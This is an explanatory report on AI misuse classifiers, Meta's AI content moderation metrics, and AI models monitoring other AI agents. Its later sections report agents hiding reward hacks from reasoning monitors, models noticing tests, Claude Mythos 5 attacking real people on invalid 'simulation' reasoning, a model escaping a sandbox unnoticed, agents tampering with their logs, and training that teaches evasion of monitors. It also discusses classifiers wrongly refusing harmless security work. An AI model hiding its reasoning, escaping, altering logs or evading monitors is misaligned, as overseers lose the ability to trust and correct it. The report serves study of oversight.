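The reports describe signals in the most detail for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

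The signals it describes are mostly about the accounts and not the wording:

- large volumes of requests aimed at a few abilities
- repetitive structure
- synchronised timing
- shared payment methods
- matching network addresses and request metadata
- reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour

The campaigns grew, or Anthropic got better at finding them. In its September report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The operators used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in one, the traffic quickly moved to the other. The company therefore tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It also uses classifiers built to recognise extraction and can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

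Attackers can also respond to safeguards by switching models. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, another Chinese company, gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of its Fable model because of the model's safeguards. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to a competitor's model, which they considered less well protected.

The attributions are based largely on Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names and supports export controls against China. The signals are plausible, since it is hard to run thousands of accounts without sharing anything between them. The September report doesn't show how often the signals fail, because it describes its cases as notable and novel rather than typical and can't include campaigns that Anthropic missed.

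### Harmless work that gets blocked

Published rates of wrongful refusal cover narrow subjects. When Sharma and colleagues used their improved method with rules on all four kinds of weapon instead of chemical weapons alone, the false positive rate on live traffic was about 1.74%. The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals under the chemical weapons rules was an average over all conversations, and the increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

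Cybersecurity is a harder subject to restrict because it comes up throughout ordinary programming. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, summarizes a TechCrunch report on complaints about Anthropic's Fable in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said the model refused even to read a blog post. Another specialist, Matt Suiche, said a request to write secure code triggered the safeguards, and he suspected that they reacted to keywords. These individual complaints don't show how often such errors occur, but they describe the error one would expect from a classifier that relies on topic instead of intent.

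Fable switches to Claude Opus 4.8 when its safeguards are triggered. This is milder than a refusal, and it makes a false alarm less disruptive for someone whose task the older model can handle.

By 1 July Fable had a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases it blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This figure measures only how often the classifier detected a known attack. Palmiotti and Suiche had complained about the false positive rate, which could have risen or fallen.

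Even a low rate of false alarms matters for agents, because they make so many requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests, independently, an agent that makes 200 of them has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. With 1,000 requests the chance is 39%. In practice false alarms cluster, so most agents will never trigger one, while an agent that tests a company's defences may trigger them constantly. A person can rephrase a blocked question, but an agent working overnight may stop. For automated work, companies should therefore report the share of tasks interrupted as well as the share of requests.

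Account monitoring also makes mistakes. A university that sends a model 50,000 similar questions from one network to study its answers looks much like a company copying the model. Anthropic says it strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters often exploited those routes. Honest researchers and founders now face the same checks, and the February account gives no figure for wrongly blocked customers.

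### The pause in new releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his reason: the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. The essay is better known for a six-week delay to the company's next model. Unlike that delay, the release pause has no fixed end.

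In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't define the standard or specify whether the classifiers miss too much or block too much. A more capable model can do more damage when a classifier misses something, so the company should flag content at a lower probability of harm. The threshold is 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If λ rises from 99 to 990, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the same classifier blocks many more honest requests. A classifier that is good enough for one model can therefore be inadequate for the next, even if it is just as accurate.

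The pause applies only to new models, so the ones already on sale remain available with their existing safeguards. Zhipu's move from Fable to Opus 4.6 suggests that some attackers will settle for an older model if it is easier to misuse.

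## Judging a deployed system from its published results

People outside a company can rarely test its monitor, because they have access to neither the monitor nor its traffic. They depend on what the company publishes, which may be very little. Google, for example, has released no accuracy figures for SAFE. Meta publishes far more, and in 2026 it gave language models much of the work that human reviewers had done on Facebook and Instagram. Its figures are therefore a useful example of what published results can and can't show.

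### Meta's move from human reviewers to AI

By May 2025 Meta was using language models to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule, according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods. It would rely less on outside vendors, but people would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

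By June, language models at Meta had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and the company planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account that mentions four sources.

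In defense of the change, Meta told the Guardian in November that in its latest tests the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a very different account that employees gave the Guardian. They said the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that break no rule. Users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

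The employees are unnamed and give no error rates, and they may hear mainly about cases that went wrong. But they describe things that a test of a model's decisions would miss, such as whether anyone is left to fix an error. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs after its AI agents underdelivered. The plan covered the whole company, so its cancellation is only weak evidence about moderation.

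### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Both percentages are relative to human error rates that Meta hasn't published. Finding 10% more violations could mean that the detection rate rose from 30% to 33%, or from 90% to 99%.

About 91% of Facebook's removals were correct at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If human reviewers were equally accurate, 1,000 of their removals would include 910 correct ones and 90 mistakes. With 10% more violations found and 13% fewer mistakes, the models would make about 1,001 correct removals and 78 wrong ones. By this rough calculation, about 7% of the models' removals would still be mistakes, compared with 9% of the reviewers'.

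Meta doesn't describe the posts in its tests, and comparing its models with people is fair only if both judged the same posts. Language models already clear many of the easy posts, so the posts that reach people are harder than average. A model tested on ordinary posts would look good compared with people whose error rate was measured on the harder ones.

A published result also depends on who decided which answers were right. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. This is a sensible standard, but experienced reviewers make mistakes. The Decoder reports that Meta trains the models on past human decisions, so the models may have learned some of the same mistakes, and the test would count those as correct.

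An average can also hide large differences between languages. Suppose that people made mistakes equally often in every language, and that four-fifths of the test posts were in major languages. If the models made 20% fewer mistakes on those posts and 15% more on the rest, their mistakes as a share of the human total would be

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.87

or 13% fewer. Meta's figure and its employees' complaint could therefore both be accurate. Meta does say that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but this describes coverage, not accuracy.

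The figures may also be out of date. Meta gave the same two percentages in June, shortly after telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Unless new tests produced identical results, the November statement may describe a model that Meta has since replaced.

The results that Meta published in March have similar gaps:

| Published result | What an outsider can't tell |
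|---|---|
| 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many others got through, and how many honest messages the system stopped |
| Twice as much sexual solicitation caught as by review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes | How many posts this covers, and whether both judged the same ones |
| Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Whether impersonation fell, or people noticed or reported it less |
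| 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations | How views changed over the same period without the system |

The solicitation result is the most informative because it covers both misses and false alarms. None of these results, including the 13% and 10%, is reported separately for AI-written and human-written posts, so a model could do better than people on the whole test but worse than people on scams polished by a chatbot.

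### What the regular disclosures measure

Meta also reports on its moderation twice a year. Three of its measures sound alike but answer different questions.

#### Proactive rate

The proactive rate is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it:

proactive rate = removed before a report / all removed

The formula excludes harmful posts that stay up. For example, scammers might use a chatbot to double their output, and the new scams might look so ordinary that fewer users report them.

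| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Removed before a report | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Removed after a report | 1,000 | 600 |
| Never removed | 1,000 | 7,400 |
| Proactive rate | 89% | 95% |
| Share removed before a report | 80% | 60% |

The proactive rate rises by six points while more than seven times as many harmful posts stay up. Each valid report that is rejected also makes the rate slightly higher than it should be, because a reported post that stays up never counts as a removal. Dupré notes that Futurism found Meta leaving up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users had reported them.

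In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta concedes that its proactive rate, the share of removed content it found before users reported it, "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The rate can also change when Meta changes how it counts reports. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), the rate rose for several types of violation in 2023 because the company stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but those figures also leave out the scam ads it never removed.

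#### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of views that go to violating content. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares it to the concentration of a pollutant in air. The company samples content that people saw and checks how much of it was violating, so the measure includes what the monitor missed.

Prevalence is the better measure, and it provides some evidence in favour of the new systems. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

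However, Meta may have changed how it measures prevalence at the same time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that AI would help to measure prevalence and that the next reports would reflect this. The next report was the one that showed the fall in nudity, a drop of about 3 views in 10,000. If the new method wrongly labelled 3 fewer harmless views in 10,000 as nudity than the old one did, measured prevalence would fall by that much even if nothing had changed on Facebook.

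A published prevalence figure can change because of how reviewers label content. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked.

A company might want AI to do the labelling because a simple random sample would need more than a million labelled views to estimate a prevalence of 0.075% to within 0.005 percentage points. Weighted sampling by score, as in Wu and Resnick's simulations, needs far fewer. A company that changes its labelling method can have people label part of the sample for a few more quarters so that outsiders can compare the two methods.

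Prevalence, the share of views that go to harmful content, can mislead even when it is measured perfectly. If harmless AI-generated videos double total views while views of harmful content stay the same, prevalence halves. A scam ad shown to a few hundred carefully targeted victims barely raises prevalence, however much money they lose.

#### Precision and appeals

Meta first published worldwide precision figures in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were around 91% and 92%, respectively. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of removed content, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. The samples cover multiple languages, but the published figures are worldwide averages. They don't measure how much harmful content is missed,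 and precision can rise just because more of the incoming posts are harmful.

Meta also reports the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people post, which is a more flattering figure. Both figures are legitimate, but users of the two platforms post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of each hundred billion is 100 million.

When a platform changes its rules, its results become even harder to compare over time. In January 2025 Meta decided to act on less serious violations mainly when users reported them. SMEX (2025), a digital-rights group, argued that Meta's apparently good results for the first quarter of that year probably didn't reflect what was happening on its platforms, because the changes had affected how the company assessed and reported violations. A platform that stops removing doubtful posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its monitor hasn't improved.

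Appeals are a useful check because they come from outside the company's own sampling. They are also more independent of the models if people decide them, as 凤凰网科技 says they usually do at Meta. But the number of successful appeals also falls when appealing becomes harder. If there are 1,000 wrongful removals each year, but users file 200 appeals one year and 50 the next, and reviewers grant half of them, reversals drop from 100 to 25. The employees' complaint that users struggle to reach anyone therefore matters when interpreting a fall in reversals.

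An outside audit doesn't necessarily settle these questions. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditor examined the company's reported metrics but gave no assurance about whether Meta had identified and labelled violating content correctly.

#### The EU reporting duty

The Digital Services Act requires more disclosure than most voluntary reports provide. Article 15 requires all but the smallest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language. Meta moved its own reports to a twice-yearly schedule in 2026, partly to align them with this requirement.

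The 13% figure lacks this breakdown by language, though the breakdown needn't cover languages such as Arabic or Hindi. Article 15 itself doesn't specify how to calculate the error rate. If a company counted only the automated removals it later reversed, it would again be reporting mostly on appeals, and it would leave out every harmful post its system had allowed. The article also doesn't require separate figures for AI-written content.

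### Requests from the Oversight Board and civil society

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. Within days of the March announcement, the board's four co-chairs responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They asked Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and to show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They also called for regular audits based on actual performance, and independent oversight of the change.

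The Board later took public comments on language models in moderation. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), submitted in October by a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, concentrates on questions a simple test might leave out: whether models can understand coded language, whether they also check comments, usernames and audio, and whether they treat accounts with large followings like any others. One example is an AI-generated video celebrating the Holocaust, in which a juice-box emoji stands for Jews. A monitor that read only the caption could easily miss the meaning.

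Other groups were more worried about the loss of staff. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) argues that cuts to safety teams do the most harm where political tensions are high and moderation was already weak. It also says Meta plans to replace 90% of its moderation with AI, although the June reports gave that figure only for some types of content.

In 2020, EFF asked for automated moderation to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By July 2026 it had evidently given up on automated moderation being temporary, since York and McSherry (2026) titled their article for the group *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

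### Figures to request

The requests for test results and audits would be more useful if they named the numbers. An outsider judging a system like Meta's could ask for these:

- **Error rates by provenance:** the detection rate and false positive rate for human-written, AI-written and unclassified posts, with an explanation of how the company told them apart.
- **A random audit of content that the monitor didn't flag:** how many items people checked, how they chose them, and how many turned out to be harmful.
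- **The same error rates by language and type of violation,** with the number of items behind each.
- **Rejected user reports:** how many there were, and how many of a random sample people would have upheld.
- **Appeals:** how many users could appeal, how many did, how many won, and whether a person or a model decided.
- **The source of the correct answers:** who or what labelled the test items, how often the labellers disagreed, and how often people overruled any AI labels.
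- **The test itself:** its date, the version of the model, and the raw counts for both the AI system and the human reviewers on the same items.

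## When one AI model monitors another

AI companies also watch for misconduct by their own models. An agent that works alone for hours may misunderstand its task, use a password it wasn't given, or attack the wrong computer. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so a second language model often checks it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as typical. The monitor may read the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes down as it works, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

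The monitor may be a copy of the agent, or a model trained on much the same data. The company that runs the monitor has often also trained the agent. Spam filters rarely had either relationship to the people who wrote the spam.

### Shared mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most items even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how much more two models agree than their accuracy predicts. They call the measure CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

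CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On a multiple-choice question, observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two and spread their wrong answers evenly. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

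A monitor that only flags or allows has just one way to be wrong about an item, which makes the calculation simple. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful items. If they were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of those items. If they actually agree on 91%, their CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When two monitors have the same miss rate *m*, CAPA on the harmful items equals the ordinary correlation *r* between their errors, and the share that both miss is

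m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If the two monitors' errors are independent, 1% of harmful items get past both, but this rises to 5.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the rate for other correlations.

| Correlation between errors | Missed by both, out of 1,000 harmful items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

A weaker monitor can be the better second monitor if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first monitor misses 10% of harmful items and the second independently misses 20%, only 2% of harmful items get past both. Adding a second monitor also causes more false alarms if either one can raise an alarm. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, together they wrongly flag about 2% when their false alarms are independent and about 1.5% when their false alarms correlate at 0.5.

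An operator can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap by running both on the same labelled items. If each monitor misses 10% of 500 harmful items, both would miss about 5 of the same items if their misses were independent and about 27 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, a difference large enough to detect even with a fairly small test.

#### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a model gives higher marks to models like itself. They asked the models each of 8,707 exam questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how much its answers resembled the judge's. Nine models then judged the open-ended answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers.

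The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

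A likely reason is that a judge without the correct answers has to rely on its own knowledge, so it accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. A monitor that checks an agent's work for mistakes has the same problem. Deliberate misconduct is different because it doesn't necessarily involve a factual error. A monitor that would fail the same exam questions as an agent may still notice the agent leaking a confidential file.

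More capable models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that copies and close relatives wouldn't inflate the result. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Buying the monitor from another company therefore helps less than it may seem to.

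These results come from multiple-choice exams and old models, and none of the questions asked a model to recognise harm. Goel and colleagues also point out that they found correlations, not causes. To show that similarity itself makes a judge lenient, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable. The results are a good reason to measure the overlap between an agent and its monitor, but they don't show how large it is for any particular pair.

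Similarity between models also matters in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two had differed more at the start. A company that uses one model to label training data for a monitor may therefore improve the monitor more by choosing a labeling model that differs from it, provided the labels are good enough.

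### Leniency towards one's own work

The simplest way to monitor an agent is to ask it whether what it has just done was safe. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that asking a model to judge what it has just done makes it a worse monitor.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the main experiment, a model wrote a patch, a small change to fix a fault in real software, and then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The researchers compared the ratings the model gave in the same reply, in its next turn, and in a new conversation where the patch was presented as coming from the user.

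AUROC, the measure used for the ratings, is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. In the same reply, the model put a working and a broken patch in the wrong order about 11% of the time, compared with 1% in a new conversation. Ratings rose mostly for broken patches, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch.

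The effect was sometimes much larger. In one test, the researchers hid instructions in the code that led the model to write insecure patches. Models in one setting were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that they had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked a confidential document and rated the leak 0 out of 10 for risk, after rating the same action 9 or 10 in a new conversation. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

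When the patch arrived in a new conversation, telling the model who wrote it made little difference. Average ratings stayed within about half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, another model or nobody. The leniency occurred when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Letting a model reason more before rating didn't reliably help.

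A normal test could easily miss this, because teams usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by a person or another model. On fixed patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that had worked badly on the model's own fresh patches. Suppose a team blocks any patch rated below 6 because nearly every broken patch in its fixed set scored lower than that. In live use, the agent may give its own broken patches a 7, and those patches will get through.

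Copying the action into a new conversation and having the model judge it there is an easy way to remove its leniency towards its own output. This doesn't fix the mistakes that both copies share, because a fresh copy of the model has the same gaps in its knowledge. Khullar and colleagues note that their tasks were short and simple, so the leniency could be stronger or weaker in a session of many hours.

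### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This gives the monitor an account of why the model is doing what it does, which spam filters never had. The account is useful only as long as the model writes down the reasoning that matters to its actions.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how training can spoil it. Models in training sometimes find a way to get a good score without doing the task properly, known as a reward hack. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for such hacks accidentally reached the written reasoning as well. Google analysed the run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

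- Words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that the signs of hacking rose in line with the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model's reasoning mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there were 126 hacks, of which the reasoning mentioned 80 and left out 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would then have missed about four times as many hacks as before. A team that only counted suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

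In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. This run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Reasoning can also become less informative without any such accident. AISI measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down their working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers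 told them to, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this without instructions.

Written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model hides nothing. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

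A monitor that accepted such reasoning without checking it would allow the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, so a monitor from a different company might accept the same bad argument. Nobody has published a test of this, but a simple one would compare the monitor's detection rates for the same actions with and without the justification.

### Models that suspect a test

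A model can change its behavior because it is being tested, unlike the old spam that moderators use to test a filter. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in AISI's pre-release tests, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

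A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic has used tools that examine a model's internal state to look for cases where this awareness does affect behaviour. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, test awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

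A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it does in real use. If it behaves better, tests could greatly understate its misconduct. As an invented example, suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks that it takes for a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test runs. Testers would then see misconduct in 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1%, or about 0.14%, of runs, which is about a seventh of the real rate. But Mythos 5 attacked people partly because it thought they weren't real, and a model like that may behave worse in tests than in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat bad behaviour as important evidence when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their own case supports this, because the model was wrong about the simulation.

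Test awareness also affects the monitor's measured detection rate. If agents write less when they think somebody is watching, staged misconduct gives the monitor less to read than real misconduct would, and tests understate the detection rate. They overstate it if only the clumsiest misconduct still occurs in tests. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying records of real sessions, where the agent's behaviour is already fixed, but a replay can't reproduce the leniency of a model that is judging what it has just done.

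### An outside view of Anthropic's monitoring

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. It rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers don't want) as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog.

The independent evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples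 that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence had suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's check. The criticism is more credible because the company it criticises checked it before publication. METR's reasoning also implies that safety will depend more on the monitors as models improve, since limited capability won't last as a safeguard.

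### What carries over from moderation and fraud

Phishing filters did much better on some generators than on others. A monitor of agents may also do better on some models than on others, so an operator should test it on each model it watches. Given Khullar and colleagues' results, the test also has to use the same conversation format as live monitoring, and include fresh actions as well as stored ones.

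Signals outside the text are useful here too. Microsoft's filter stopped a phishing campaign whose wording and code were new because it also looked at senders, recipients and domains. For an agent, comparable signals include the computers it contacts, the files it opens and the passwords it uses. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and other technical records as well as in reasoning. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A detection rate doesn't show such a delay, which matters more for an agent that is still acting than for a post that someone can delete.

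These signals are weaker if the agent can alter the records. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported agents that tried to tamper with their own logs, though the agents still described the attempts openly in their reasoning. Rein argues that companies should treat everything an agent produces as untrusted, and protect the systems that record it as carefully as any other security system. Checking a receipt against the card payment serves the same purpose in fraud screening.

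However, a record of actions isn't enough by itself. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the version with the weakest protections, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The Mythos 5.2 model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the rise may reflect more skill at escaping as well as at looking innocent. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

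Auditing items that the monitor didn't flag is at least as necessary here as in moderation, but random sampling hardly works because incidents are so rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

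A random audit of 2,000 of those transcripts would almost certainly have found nothing, and that result would rule out only rates above about 0.15%. Auditors therefore have to concentrate on the sessions where serious harm was possible, as Anthropic did by looking for internet access, and they can miss harm if they guess wrong about where to look.

An earlier and smaller search shows how such a guess can fail. Anthropic had an AI agent look for the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a group that included one of the four incidents. That incident was found only when staff collected transcripts to share with METR. The security blog's commentary mentions that Anthropic also failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse. Making a monitor more accurate doesn't help with material that never reaches it. An operator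 can guard against such gaps by regularly sending known test items through every route the monitor is supposed to cover.

### What does not carry over

Moderators deal with harm that appears in perhaps one post in a hundred or a thousand. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Lesser misconduct is surely more common, and Anthropic deliberately searched a broad range of transcripts, so this isn't the rate for any particular kind of work. But a monitor for the worst cases that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of those transcripts would raise about 48,000 false alarms for four real incidents.

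Having few incidents also means having few labelled examples. Anthropic's large search found all four known incidents, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test also wasn't independent, because the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like. And since Claude did the reviewing, the result could be missing any kind of misconduct that Claude tends to overlook. A second review by a different model, or by people reading a sample of what Claude cleared, would give some idea of how much Claude missed.

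A company can stage more examples, but the agent may notice that they are staged. Järviniemi and colleagues took a more promising approach and reran a real incident many times with small changes.

The largest difference is that the monitor's owner often also trains the model being monitored. A bank can't retrain the people who defraud it, but an AI company that finds a fault in its agent can try to correct it in the next version. The company can also run the agent as often as it likes and examine its internal state.

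A company can also ruin the monitor by training an agent to avoid its alarms. This training gives the agent the kind of feedback that the attackers had in the HateBench experiment, over far more tries. The agent may learn to behave well, or it may learn to do the same things in ways that the monitor doesn't recognise, and the alarm rate falls either way. In Google's run, signs of hacking in the solutions revealed the change, because the penalty had affected the reasoning more than the behaviour.

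A company can limit the damage by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to evaluate the agent. Even that monitor becomes somewhat less useful if staff repeatedly choose the version of the agent that triggers the fewest alarms, because they will tend to pick versions whose misconduct the monitor misses.
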